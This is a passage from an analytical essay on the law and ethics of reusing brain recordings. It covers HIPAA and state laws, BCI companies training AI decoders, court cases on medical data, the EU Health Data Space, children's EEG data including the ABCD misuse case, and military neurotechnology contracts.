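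A hospital's own copy of the data from a Neuralink implant would normally count as part of the patient's record, so the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* goes too far when it places this data outside HIPAA altogether. Kristen Mathews, a lawyer at Cooley, makes a more careful claim in The Record's *As scientists show they can read inner speech, brain implant ‘pioneers’ fight*, saying that HIPAA does not protect neural data in some research studies. The same article reports that state consumer privacy laws do not cover research studies and clinical trials either.

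| Recording | HIPAA | Research rules | State neural data laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's EEG with the patient's name | Applies | May apply to research, but secondary studies under HIPAA are exempt | Generally do not apply |
| De-identified copy of that EEG | Does not apply | Common Rule does not apply | Generally do not apply, though California restricts re-identification |
| Trial recording held by an implant company | Often does not apply | Apply to the trial | Generally do not apply |
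| Stream from an implant on general sale, held by its maker | Depends on the maker's role in care | Apply only if someone does research on it | May apply if HIPAA does not |

The last row will matter more as companies move from trials to sales. If the maker runs a cloud service on a clinic's behalf, it is probably a business associate under HIPAA. If the patient has an account directly with the maker, the stream may be consumer data, and a state law may require consent for new uses if the company meets the law's thresholds. The patient would not notice any difference. One remedy, which *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States* attributes to the *Neurotechnology Futures Study*, is to extend HIPAA's privacy rule to identifiable data that people obtain and use outside medicine.

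Extending HIPAA would also extend its weaknesses. Julian Sandbrink and Michael Young compared HIPAA, the GDPR and other rules in *Communications Medicine* in July 2026. Mass General Brigham's *Strategies to Strengthen Data Privacy for Brain-Computer Interface Users* (2026) lists the five gaps they found in how those rules cover implants. The rules rely too much on conventional de-identification, give people limited control, risk conflating different kinds of consent, contain few safeguards against misuse and leave ownership unclear. A company's consent form would have to address most of these gaps because no statute does.

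### What BCI companies say about training

Synchron, which makes an implant that surgeons insert through a blood vessel, has been the most open about its plans. In March 2025 it announced Chiral, a foundation model of human cognition that it would train with the chipmaker Nvidia on "deidentified data" (Synchron, 2025). It said it had 20 patient-years of experience with the implant and that the model would improve as it deployed more devices. Australia's National Reconstruction Fund Corporation, an investor in Synchron, later published a company description that calls the implant "now powered by Chiral AI".

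Twenty patient-years is about 175,000 hours, more than twice the size of the largest EEG collection in *LaBraM at Scale*. But that figure is how long people have had the implant, and much of that time may have gone unrecorded. The company wants to use the model beyond the patients' own devices, to advance "BCI, brain health and future AI systems". Its announcement mentions de-identification but not what the trial participants consented to.

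Synchron's *Privacy Policy* (2023) excludes clinical trials and leaves them to trial protocols and consent forms. Paradromics' *Privacy Policy* (2026) contains the same exclusion in almost the same words. Blackrock Neurotech and Precision Neuroscience, two other implant companies, address their online policies to users of their websites and online services. Finding out what a participant agreed to therefore requires the consent form. Federally supported clinical trials must post one version of the form on a public website, but privately funded trials do not have to.

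Paradromics classes neural signals as sensitive and promises to describe secondary research on neural data in separate consent forms, with IRB approval and consent "where required". It also de-identifies data for research and "product improvement", and its policy does not treat de-identified data as personal information. The promise of separate consent forms might not apply to training a shared decoder if that counts as product improvement rather than secondary research. Paradromics is developing one implant for people who cannot communicate and another to monitor brain states in mental health. A participant in a speech trial might reasonably want to know whether their recordings will help build the mental health implant.

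J. Galen Buckwalter, who is quadriplegic, had 384 electrodes implanted in his brain in 2024 for a California Institute of Technology (Caltech) study of how the brain signals the hands to grasp. Some are in his prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions and inner speech. He told The Record that Caltech's consent form gave the university "carte blanche" over his data. The form also gave him no right to see the data. The lead researcher was open to changing it, and Caltech said it was evaluating Buckwalter's concerns.

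Buckwalter's worry about inner speech has some basis. The same article reports that Stanford researchers decoded the inner speech of four people with ALS or stroke, with word error rates of 26% to 54% for large vocabularies. Such decoding is still far from reliable, and the result does not show that anyone could recover inner speech from a recording made to study grasping. But a participant who signed a consent form about hand movements cannot control whether someone tries to decode inner speech from the recording.

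He and other implant users have formed the BCI Pioneers Coalition, which is working with Mathews on an addendum for consent forms in all brain implant studies. IRBs could adopt a similar addendum without waiting for a new law. *Mind the gap* (Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues, 2025) offers them a framework for reviewing implant studies that includes data management.

### Why patients might want their data reused

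Other patients stand to gain the most from shared training, because it shortens calibration. If every company had to discard its data when a trial ended, the next participants would have to produce much of the same data again after undergoing brain surgery.

Hospital EEG offers a more immediate benefit. According to Cleveland Clinic, an experienced technologist may need up to two hours to review a 24-hour recording, and intensive care staff usually check recordings every one to two hours. A patient can have seizures for most of the time between checks before anyone notices. The clinic is working with the company Piramidal on a model that would monitor EEG continuously. Piramidal trained it on nearly a million hours of EEG from public datasets, the clinic and other partners, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Takeaways on Cleveland Clinic’s New AI Co-Pilot for Brain ICU Care*.

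A requirement to ask each patient would make such a model worse, perhaps much worse. Many patients in old archives have died or moved, and those who answer tend to differ from those who don't, so the model could be less accurate for the missing groups.

*Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* draws on interviews with patients and research participants, who conditionally approved of sharing neural data with companies. They hoped to help future patients, and worried mainly about privacy, security and misuse. The paper adds that not all participants know enough to understand how others might use their data later.

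Buckwalter wants to share more of his data than Caltech allows. A professor at Arizona State University plans to build a virtual clone of him from his writings and have it interact with his implants, but this requires recordings that Buckwalter cannot obtain. His complaint is about who decides how the data is used. This weakens the argument that participants' altruism justifies reuse without consent, because a person can be generous about one project and object to another.

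Researchers can respect patients' wishes about their recordings without asking every patient about every use. *Functional embeddings enable Aggregation of multi-area SEEG recordings over subjects and sessions* (2025) pooled recordings from patients being assessed for deep brain stimulation. All the patients or their guardians had consented in writing, and the researchers used the recordings only for research. Implant trials involve few people and frequent contact, so asking for consent is easy. The argument that asking is impractical is much stronger for 14,000 old hospital EEGs than for a company that can phone its few dozen participants.

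### Three cases from other medical data

No court seems to have decided a case about the reuse of patients' brain recordings held by a hospital, but cases on other medical data give some idea of what a patient who objected could expect.

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, which it had collected for ordinary care. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the British data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, because patients had no reason to expect this use and the trust had not shown that it needed so many records for a test.

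DeepMind was only the processor, so the regulator's finding was against the trust. The regulator required the trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit, but did not fine it. The hospital went on using Streams, and Google later took over the app. Andrew Prismall, a patient, sued on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, but the Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024 because the patients' circumstances varied too much for one person to represent them.

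This case is less sinister than people sometimes suggest. Streams was a medical tool that used a standard National Health Service formula instead of machine learning, and doctors found it useful. The trust's mistake was to treat product testing as part of each patient's care. A hospital that gave a start-up its EEG archive to test a seizure alarm could easily make the same mistake.

***Dinerstein v. Google.*** The University of Chicago's hospital shared several years of patient records with Google, which wanted to train models that predict events such as readmission. In return, the university received a perpetual licence to use the resulting models for its own research. It had removed names from the records but left in treatment dates and free-text notes. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify him by combining the dates with location data from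 his phone.

A district court dismissed the case in 2020, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023, finding that Dinerstein had not suffered a concrete injury. He did not allege that Google had tried to identify anyone, and its contract with the university forbade Google to do so. He had relied mainly on contract and privacy claims under state law because HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. The appeals court did not decide whether the sharing was lawful, and neither Google nor the university had to delete any data.

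This is the most discouraging of the three precedents for someone whose EEG was used to train a foundation model. Their complaint would be that they contributed to a product without agreeing to it, and American federal courts are unlikely to count that alone as an injury.

After a fire at his home in Ohio in 2016, Ross Compton told police that he had packed some belongings, broken a window and thrown his bags out before escaping. Police obtained a warrant for the data stored by his pacemaker. A cardiologist who reviewed his heart rate and rhythms thought it highly improbable that a man in his condition had done all that. Prosecutors charged Compton with arson and insurance fraud. In 2017 a judge refused to exclude the data, seeing little reason to treat a heartbeat as more private than other medical evidence. Compton died in 2020 before his trial, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

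HIPAA allows a hospital to comply with a warrant, and many people would think it should. But Compton needed his pacemaker, so he could not avoid carrying it. A speech implant's logs could contain everything its user has said, as well as attempted speech they decided not to voice. Police could get these logs much more easily than the court-ordered brain scans that Ienca and Andorno considered.

### The European Health Data Space

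The EU has taken a different approach in the European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in March 2025. It makes secondary use of health data easier but limits the purposes it can serve. A company or university applies to a national health data access body for a permit. If the body approves, the organisation that holds the data has to supply them, usually without asking the patients. The applicant then works on the data in a secure computing environment, from which it can download only non-personal results. It must not try to identify anyone.

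The permitted purposes include health policy, official statistics, teaching and scientific research related to health or care. Research explicitly includes developing products and "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", so a company could apply for hospital EEGs to train a seizure detector. The regulation also names purposes for which nobody may use the data:

- making decisions that harm people on the basis of their health data;
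- decisions about job offers, or worse terms for insurance or credit;
- advertising and marketing;
- developing harmful products, including weapons and products designed to be addictive;
- activities that conflict with ethical provisions in national law.

US law has no equivalent list for de-identified health data. The University of Chicago could choose what to put in its contract with Google, but a European hospital could not allow a permit holder to use its records for advertising.

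People can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that decision later. An opt-out applies only to permits granted afterwards, so it does not remove data from a project that has already begun. Governments can also override it in limited cases, such as important public-interest work by public bodies. The opt-out is weaker than the consent that Montana or Vermont requires for headband data, but stronger than any protection a patient in Ohio has, since no federal rule lets her keep her EEG out of a de-identified archive.

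The rules on secondary use start to apply in March 2029 for most data, including health records and data from medical devices and wellness apps. Clinical trial data and genetic data follow in March 2031. An implant company with European trial participants might then have to make its recordings available to a competitor, subject to trade secret protections. Very small businesses are exempt unless a country decides otherwise, but a successful headset company might be too large to qualify. Some data that companies now keep to themselves will therefore become easier to reuse.

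The protections are weakest for trained models. If a model contains no personal data, its developer can presumably take it out of the secure environment and sell it. For example, a company with a permit to train a sleep disorder detector might later adapt it to detect drowsy drivers and sell it to haulage firms. A firm that used it to dismiss a driver would be relying on a new recording of that driver, not on the patients' data, so it is doubtful whether the ban on harmful decisions would apply. The access body could try to prevent this by attaching conditions to the permit, but it would have to anticipate the later use.

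## Children's neural data

Adults who let a laboratory record their brain activity can later withdraw their consent. For a child, a parent makes that decision until the child turns 18. By then, the child may barely remember the recording, and other people may have copied it many times.

US federal research rules deal with part of this problem. Researchers generally need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement, called assent. If they are still using identifiable data when the participant turns 18, they should ask for that person's consent unless a review board waives it. As with adult patients, these duties stop once the data are de-identified, so researchers can keep using a childhood EEG without telling the person that they have it.

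### The federal rule for children under 13

The main US rule for companies is the one the FTC enforces under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It applies to commercial online services that are aimed at children under 13 or whose operators know they are collecting data from a child under 13. The operator must get a parent's verifiable consent, for example through a card payment or a photo ID check, before collecting, using or disclosing the child's personal information. The parent can also see the data, have the operator delete them and stop further collection. The rule would almost certainly cover a children's EEG headband that sends recordings to its maker through an app.

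The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended these requirements, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Personal information now includes any biometric identifier that can be used for automated or semi-automated recognition of a person. The rule's examples include fingerprints, DNA sequences, faceprints and gait patterns. One commenter asked the FTC to add EEG patterns from BCIs, but the list does not include them. EEG may still count, because the list is open-ended (it begins with "such as") and researchers have recognised people from their EEG in laboratory tests.

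Industry groups wanted the definition to cover only identifiers that a company actually uses to recognise someone. The FTC refused, partly because companies could then collect sensitive data and keep them for future use. Colorado's neural data law arguably has this weakness.

A headband maker would gain little from arguing that EEG is not biometric, because COPPA also covers information about a child that a service collects from the child and combines with an identifier, such as a name or email address. Most headband accounts include an identifier, so the argument would matter mainly for recordings that the company has separated from the account.

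The amended rule also requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says in its commentary that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral, a point also noted in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). So a headband maker that wanted to give a nine-year-old's recordings to an AI developer would have to ask the parent a second time. It would have to name the recipients or their categories and state their purposes, and it could not withhold the headband's features from a child whose parent refused. This requirement is much stronger than the notices about AI training that Connecticut and Vermont require, because the company cannot share the data if the parent does not respond.

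The second consent applies only to disclosure, though. If the maker trains its own model, the parent's original consent may be enough, provided the notice described that use. The limit on retention offers some protection, since a company may keep a child's data only as long as it reasonably needs them for the specific purpose for which it collected them, and never indefinitely. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a government case alleging that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. The FTC said at the time that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, least of all to train algorithms. Because Amazon settled, no court ruled on that interpretation.

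COPPA also defines disclosure as releasing information "in identifiable form", so a company could argue that it may share coded EEG files without parental consent. The law does not cover most research, because it applies to data that commercial services collect online, while a laboratory typically records children in person and often belongs to a university or a charity.

### Ages 13 to 17

COPPA does not protect data collected from teenagers. The rules for them vary by state, and teenagers usually give consent themselves.

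In California, a company that knows a customer is under 16 may not sell their personal information, or share it for advertising, without an opt-in. A parent decides for a child under 13, and teenagers decide for themselves from 13 to 15. From 16, customers have only the adult right to opt out. The opt-in rule does not stop a company from using the data to train its own decoder.

Colorado's protections for minors, which took effect in October 2025, apply until age 18 and address the reuse of data more directly. An online service needs consent to use a minor's data for a purpose it did not disclose at collection, unless the new purpose is reasonably necessary for the disclosed one and compatible with it. The rule covers all personal data, including a 15-year-old's sleep recordings, so it applies regardless of the dispute over whether Colorado protects only neural data used for identification.

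New York has no neural data law, but its Child Data Protection Act probably gives teenagers' recordings more protection than most neural data laws do. Since June 2025, an online service that knows a user is between 13 and 17 may process their data only if this is strictly necessary for certain listed purposes or if the teenager gives informed consent. Internal business operations are on the list, but the act excludes research and development from them. Training a new decoder on the recordings therefore seems to require consent.

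State laws that require a teenager's consent for the use of neural data rely on the judgment of someone who wants to use the product. A 14-year-old can understand that a gaming headset records their brain activity, but few people of any age can predict what a company might do with the recording in ten years. These laws also depend on the company knowing the customer's age. In a state without such a law, a 13-year-old has much the same protection as an adult.

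### School records

Brain recordings that a school stores of its pupils are probably education records under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which covers schools that receive federal education funding. The school generally needs a parent's written consent to release identifiable records, and the parent's rights pass to the student at 18. The school doesn't need consent to share records with a contractor that works for it under its direct control, or to release de-identified records to anyone.

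State laws also restrict the contractors. California bars educational technology companies from selling pupils' information or building profiles of pupils for non-educational purposes, but it lets them use de-identified information to improve educational products. A company could therefore use de-identified recordings from one school to train a better attention monitor for other schools. Worried parents might most want to prevent this use.

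The FTC proposed adding detailed provisions on schools to COPPA, but left them out of the 2025 amendments because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA. The FTC's older guidance therefore still applies, so a school can consent on parents' behalf only if the company uses the data for education and for no other commercial purpose. Neither COPPA nor FERPA has a provision specifically on brain recordings in classrooms.

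### The BrainCo trial in Jinhua

In the best-known classroom case, pupils at Xiaoshun Central Primary School in Jinhua, in China's Zhejiang province, wore EEG headbands in 2019 that were supposed to measure attention. BrainCo, a company with offices in China and the United States, made the headbands. According to the South China Morning Post's *Can brainwave-monitoring headbands help students focus?*, a light on the front turned blue when a pupil was relaxed, yellow when focused and red when very focused, and software let the teacher follow each child. The Irish Times' *Chinese primary school halts trial of device that monitors pupils’ brainwaves* reports that the data went to the school's computer system and that parents received some of it.

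School officials said the pupils wore the headbands willingly and their parents had consented, according to Vice's *Chinese School Made Students Wear Brainwave-Detecting Headgear*. BrainCo said the school used them for only half an hour, twice a week. Then photographs and videos spread on the social network Weibo and drew heavy criticism. Parents raised privacy concerns, and some feared the school could use the device to control their children. Ma (2019) reports in *School stops using brain monitors for students* that the local education authorities halted the use of the headbands. BrainCo maintained that the headbands were meant to train concentration, not to monitor pupils' thoughts.

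If the officials were right about consent, asking for it did not prevent the trial or settle whether it was acceptable. Parents may have agreed to something that sounded like a study aid, then objected once they saw a row of children with lights on their foreheads. A pupil would also find it hard to refuse a headband when the whole class is wearing one. Publicity stopped the trial, but it would not have helped in a school where nobody posted a video. It is unclear what happened to the recordings already made.

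In the EU, the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in education might now cover such a device. UNESCO's 2025 Recommendation addresses children more directly. According to Smedley, it describes children and young people as particularly susceptible because their brains are still developing, and advises against non-therapeutic use. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* adds that governments should protect children from specific harms, for example by prohibiting certain marketing techniques that use neural data.

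UNESCO's advice against non-therapeutic use would count against the Jinhua trial even if every parent had consented, because a headband that grades a healthy child's attention in class is hard to call therapeutic. But the same kind of product can become a treatment. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) reports that BrainCo has released an officially approved product called FocusXin for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which affects some 23 million children in China. Treating ADHD may well be a better use of the technology, but the advice would not keep a company from gathering large numbers of children's recordings this way. The advice also concerns what people do to children with a device more than what they later do with the data.

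### The Healthy Brain Network and the EEG Foundation Challenge

Many of the children's recordings that AI developers use come from research. One of the largest sources is the Healthy Brain Network, a project of the Child Mind Institute in New York that set out to study 10,000 people aged 5 to 21. According to *An open resource for transdiagnostic research in pediatric mental health and learning* (Alexander, Escalera and colleagues, 2017), the project advertised to families who were worried about a child's mental health and offered a full diagnostic evaluation, up to three feedback sessions and a modest payment. The evaluation could help a child get extra support at school, and such evaluations are often expensive, so some parents may have focused more on it than on the terms on data sharing.

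For participants under 18, a parent or guardian signed the consent form and the child gave written assent. Children had to be able to speak in full sentences of at least three words to take part. A five-year-old who meets that requirement can agree to wear an electrode cap but can hardly assess the terms of an open data licence.

All the participants, or their guardians, agreed to data sharing, but the consent process covered commercial use only from participant 701 onward. The Healthy Brain Network's *MRI and EEG Data* page marks people whose data companies may not use, and NEMAR, an archive of EEG data, lists a separate non-commercial release of data from 458 people. At least one safeguard therefore worked, since the project changed its consent form to allow a new use and did not apply the new terms to families who had signed the old form.

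In 2025 the recordings became the basis of an AI competition. Aristimunha, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *EEG Foundation Challenge*, set out the plan for contestants at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers included staff from Meta and Google DeepMind as well as two researchers from the Child Mind Institute. Contestants would train models on EEG from roughly 3,000 people, recorded through 128 electrodes during six tasks, such as watching films and searching for symbols. The models then faced two tests on people they had not seen:

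- In the first, they had to predict how quickly someone would respond in a visual task.
- In the second, they had to predict mental health scores, including one for attention problems and one, the p-factor, for a general tendency towards mental illness.

Each test measured a model's typical error, divided by the spread of the true values, so a model that always guessed the average would score about 1 and a perfect one 0. The final score was

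S = 0.3 S₁ + 0.7 S₂

where S₁ is the error on response times and S₂ the error on mental health. The organisers gave the second more weight because they considered it more important clinically. Psychiatrists still diagnose mostly from interviews and questionnaires, and a reliable signal in the EEG might reveal problems earlier.

The mental health scores came from parents' answers to a questionnaire about their child's behaviour. In 2017 the project shared such information only under a data use agreement, and the public EEG files included little more than age, sex, handedness and task performance. The open EEG releases now also include the summary scores. These reveal much less than the individual answers, and Aristimunha and colleagues say they chose traits over diagnoses to reduce the risk of misuse. Still, parents who described their child's worries to get help also supplied labels for training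 AI models.

None of this appears to have broken the terms of consent, but those terms restrict very little. The Healthy Brain Network's page lists the main licence as Creative Commons BY, while Aristimunha and colleagues list a version that also requires people to share adapted data on the same terms. Neither licence limits what the data can be used for, and Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. The median age in the first release was 10.7, so a typical participant from that group is now about 20. They could ask the institute to stop sharing their recording, but it could not recall the copies that contestants and other developers have downloaded. Researchers have continued to use the data since the contest. *Zero-Shot Neural Priors for Generalizable Cross-Subject and Cross-Task EEG Decoding* (2026) cites the challenge dataset, and BrainCodes was pretrained on the network's recordings.

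The project's protected data have tighter rules. The Child Mind Institute's *CMI Biobank Data Use Agreement* (2024) limits researchers to an approved scope of work, forbids them to identify anyone or pass the data on, and requires them to return or destroy their copies at the end. It also bans using the data in data science competitions that the institute sponsors, presumably so that contestants cannot look up the answers. The institute can therefore restrict a particular kind of AI work, but the open licence on the EEG data has no comparable restriction.

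### The misuse of ABCD data

Access agreements can also fail, as happened with the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. This federally funded project has followed more than 11,000 US children for about a decade, with regular MRI scans, clinical tests and DNA samples. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that recruiters promised families their data would be closely protected. One promotional cartoon showed a Black child who was glad that scientists were keeping her information safe.

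The National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to the data. Applicants must be established researchers, have their institution's approval, and explain what they plan to do. Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, first obtained data from a different study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. He told the NIH that he was studying differences between the sexes. In emails that emerged in a later lawsuit, a collaborator recommended this as "a sneaky way" to get data for research on race and intelligence. In 2019 Pesta and three others published a paper claiming that genes probably explained differences in intelligence between people with more and less European ancestry.

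The NIH ordered Pesta to stop working with the Philadelphia data and opened an investigation. About a year later, while still investigating him, it approved his request for the ABCD data. In 2021 it suspended his access for three years. By then his collaborators, who were not eligible for the data, had used them, and McIntire counts at least 16 papers by the group based on the children's data. Mainstream geneticists reject this work as biased and unscientific. Pesta denies misleading the NIH.

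Pesta said he had destroyed his copy but could not say whether a collaborator had made another from his home computer. McIntire also reports that in 2024 an unidentified researcher in China got the ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university.

The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* condemns the misuse and stresses that nobody released names, addresses or other direct identifiers. De-identification protected the children from exposure, but it could not stop someone from using their data to make claims about their racial group. The Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* (2026) argues that this misuse violated a basic expectation that families bring to research. Several families told McIntire that they would never have taken part had they known.

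The study's leaders had also decided not to tell families. They explained in their letter that they wanted to avoid distressing young people and drawing more attention to the papers. These reasons are understandable, but participants who were becoming adults could not object or withdraw over something they did not know about.

The NIH has since moved the data to a new system. Researchers must complete training, work at an accredited institution, have no record of misconduct and keep the data on highly secure computers. Most of these requirements might not have stopped Pesta, who had a university post and was only under investigation when he applied for the ABCD data. The rule on secure computers might have made it harder for a collaborator to work with the data at home. An applicant who lies about why they want the data could still pass the training.

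It is hard to say how common such misuse is. McIntire found at least 63 cases in which NIH genomic data were improperly released, used for unapproved purposes or left vulnerable to theft, a tiny share of the more than 92,000 data requests the agency has approved since 2007. But the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, warned that the NIH lacks the resources to monitor all downloads and may be missing violations. Sharing data also has large benefits. By the ABCD Study's count, more than 1,700 peer-reviewed articles have used its data, and its scientists defend open access with safeguards in *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*.

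No one is known to have trained an AI model in this case. But a developer could get data in the same way, by describing a medical project, and then use it to build something else. If the NIH found out, it could order the developer to delete the scans, but the developer might still have the model trained on them.

### The routes still open to developers

A US company that wants children's EEG recordings to train an attention monitor would find it hardest to buy recordings of under-13s from a headband maker, because each parent has to agree specifically to the disclosure. It could more easily train on recordings from its own customers under 13, provided that it tells parents and does not keep the data too long. For customers aged 13 to 17, it may need only the teenager's own agreement, and many states have no special rule for minors that would prevent this. The company could also get de-identified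 recordings through a contract with a school.

The simplest route is to download the Healthy Brain Network's open releases. The company would not need to contact a parent, prove a purpose or wait for a committee's approval, and it would get better recordings than a headband can make, along with mental health scores. COPPA does not apply to recordings a non-profit made in a laboratory, and state consumer privacy laws generally exempt research data or de-identified data. The stricter rules may even increase demand for research archives by making consumer data harder to use.

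The Child Mind Institute could put future EEG releases behind the agreement that already protects its questionnaires, and contact participants when they turn 18. The agreement would slow honest researchers, especially those at small institutions, and the ABCD case shows that it would not stop a determined liar. But it would create enforceable obligations. Pesta lost his access and his job for breaking the terms on restricted data, and a federal judge dismissed his lawsuit over the firing. Someone who used the openly licensed EEG for an equally objectionable purpose might not have broken any terms.

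## Defence and intelligence uses

An open licence like the Healthy Brain Network's lets anyone, including a military laboratory, use the recordings. According to *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026), the US Defense Department has funded BCIs since at least the 1970s. But official records mostly describe research and development, and there seems to be no public evidence that any armed force has made a brain-reading device standard equipment.

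### DARPA's search for an interface without surgery

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds the Pentagon's riskier research. Its Revolutionizing Prosthetics programme gave patients brain implants that let them control and feel a prosthetic arm, and fly an aircraft in simulation. Few healthy pilots would accept brain surgery to fly a drone, and *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development*, a paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), calls such implants "fundamentally incompatible" with use by able-bodied troops.

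DARPA announced the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3, in March 2018. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) lists the six organisations it funded: Battelle, Carnegie Mellon University, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Palo Alto Research Center, Rice University and Teledyne Scientific. They were to build wearable devices that read from the brain and write to it. DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* lists the control of drones and "active cyber defense systems" as possible uses. The target was 16 independent channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, each able to read or write within 50 milliseconds.

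DARPA now lists N3 as complete, but its summary gives no results. The agency's next programme suggests N3's target was too ambitious. Firefox, for which DARPA held a meeting for potential bidders in September 2026, would shine safe beams of light into the head and detect microscopic movements of nerve cell membranes as the cells fire. DARPA's *Proposer Day* announcement says the agency already has an optical system that records neural signals at cortical depth in humans, but DARPA also says current experimental models have only one sensor channel and produce more data than conventional computers can easily handle. It proposes to spend 36 months on scanners that read several brain regions at once and on analogue computers to process the signals.

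Johns Hopkins APL used a similar optical approach in N3, so Firefox probably builds on that work. If so, the programme, which originally aimed for 16 channels that could read and write, is now starting with one that reads.

Firefox also has little obvious use for old EEG recordings, because light reflected from moving membranes is a very different signal from voltage on the scalp. Consumer or hospital archives could instead be used in more conventional military projects, which monitor fatigue and attention.

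### Monitoring soldiers and pilots

The best-documented monitoring project uses technology that is already on sale. SBIR's *PRISM (Persistent Readiness Insight & Sensing for Mission optimization)* (2025), an entry in a federal small-business award database, records a $1.2 million Air Force contract with Neurable, a Boston start-up. Under the contract, which runs from June 2025 to February 2027, Neurable is to develop a "persistent readiness monitoring system" for Air Force Special Operations Command and an air support group.

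Service members would wear hearing protection with built-in EEG electrodes while on duty and Neurable's consumer EEG headphones, which sell for about $500, while off duty. Algorithms would use the data to estimate attention, stress, mental fatigue and reaction time, and to check for signs of mild traumatic brain injury. Neurable also plans to add data on heart rate variability, movement, and facial or eye movements. The system could then give immediate feedback to "both the soldier and commander".

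UNESCO's Recommendation calls on governments to stop employers from collecting such data outside working hours, when the consumer headphones would record. A commander with access to Neurable's feedback could also use it to decide who flies. Adam Molnar, the company's co-founder, told Sternstein that the feedback is "informational and user-centered", much like a heart-rate monitor, though that may describe only what the soldier sees. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation worries that superiors could discriminate against people whose brains don't respond to neurofeedback training, in which the wearer tries to change their own brain signals.

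Other contracts are similar in scale:

- SBIR's *Decoding Cognitive Fatigue* (2023) records $1.9 million from the Army to Neurable for work that was due to end in March 2025. The government redacted the abstract.
- Aptima (2025) announced a Defense Health Agency contract to develop a miniature fNIRS sensor that assesses the readiness of pilots and air crew.
- Arctop won an Air Force contract to decode cadets' brain activity during simulated training, so that another company's AI could adjust the exercise as they went.

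These are all development contracts, and most of the evidence that the products work comes from the companies. Neurable, for example, says that in an Air Force test of its headphones, some signal features did not differ significantly from those of a conventional wet-electrode system. That result doesn't show that a commander could rely on the score in combat.

### The case for military research

Military funding has supported some of the field's most valuable medical work. Sternstein reports that a Defense Department programme is contributing $2.3 million to trials of BrainGate, the implant research that also produced Casey Harrell's speech interface. ALS is associated with military service, so veterans could also benefit. A Pentagon-backed consortium has put $2 million into a visual prosthesis that combines a camera with AI and a brain implant. Soldiers who lose limbs or sight in combat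 have a strong claim to the benefits of this research, which also helps civilians.

Monitoring can also protect healthy soldiers. Repeated blasts can injure the brain without an obvious wound, and an early warning could keep someone from returning to the range too soon. Howell-Munson, Piper and colleagues report in *Real-Time Brain Health Monitoring During Blast Overpressure Using EEG Integrated Hearing Protection* that Neurable's device could identify signs of cumulative strain in people exposed to blasts in training. All five authors worked for Neurable, so independent confirmation would help. Fatigue is another risk, since a drowsy pilot endangers everyone on board. William Aue of the Air Force Research Laboratory suspects that many service members would welcome a real-time fatigue monitor if they thought it made them better at their jobs.

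*Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, a 2025 study, argues that enhancement must meet much stricter ethical conditions than treatment. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to recordings. A soldier's EEG from a blast study could also help train a readiness score, and a researcher on the blast study leads Neurable's Air Force project. James Giordano of the National Defense University, speaking for himself, would allow such data to be used only for the wellbeing of the person they came from. He also wants ongoing consent, with no penalty for refusing. Applied strictly, his rule would stop researchers from using one injured soldier's data to help another, so some exception for medical research seems necessary.

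### What is documented for China

There is less public evidence on China, and some of it comes from the United States, a rival. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes. It said they used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including "purported brain-control weaponry". The department published no description of such a weapon, so the listing is weak evidence that China had built one.

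Chinese military researchers also publish openly. In 2016, a team at the National University of Defense Technology, which the armed forces run, published work on steering a car with EEG. Many civilian laboratories do this kind of research, and it is weak evidence of what the military uses.

China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A Chinese headset company might therefore struggle to refuse a request for its customers' recordings, though there is no public evidence of one. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation told Sternstein that China is one of the few countries with national ethical principles for BCIs, but may be the least likely to use them.

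### Where privacy laws stop

State neural data laws impose duties on companies and generally exempt public bodies. The US Constitution also generally prevents states from controlling how federal agencies operate, so a state would struggle to regulate the Pentagon.

HIPAA covers military hospitals but has exceptions for defence and intelligence. A hospital may disclose a service member's records, without the member's authorisation, for activities that military commanders consider necessary to the mission. It may also give anyone's records to authorised federal officials for lawful intelligence work. The exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it, so a hospital can refuse unless the officials have some other legal power to obtain the records.

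**The EU.** The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. A French intelligence agency that analyses brain recordings is therefore subject to French law. However, the Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU law still applies when a government orders telecoms companies to hand over customers' data, and the same reasoning would probably protect the customers of a headset company that supplied the recordings.

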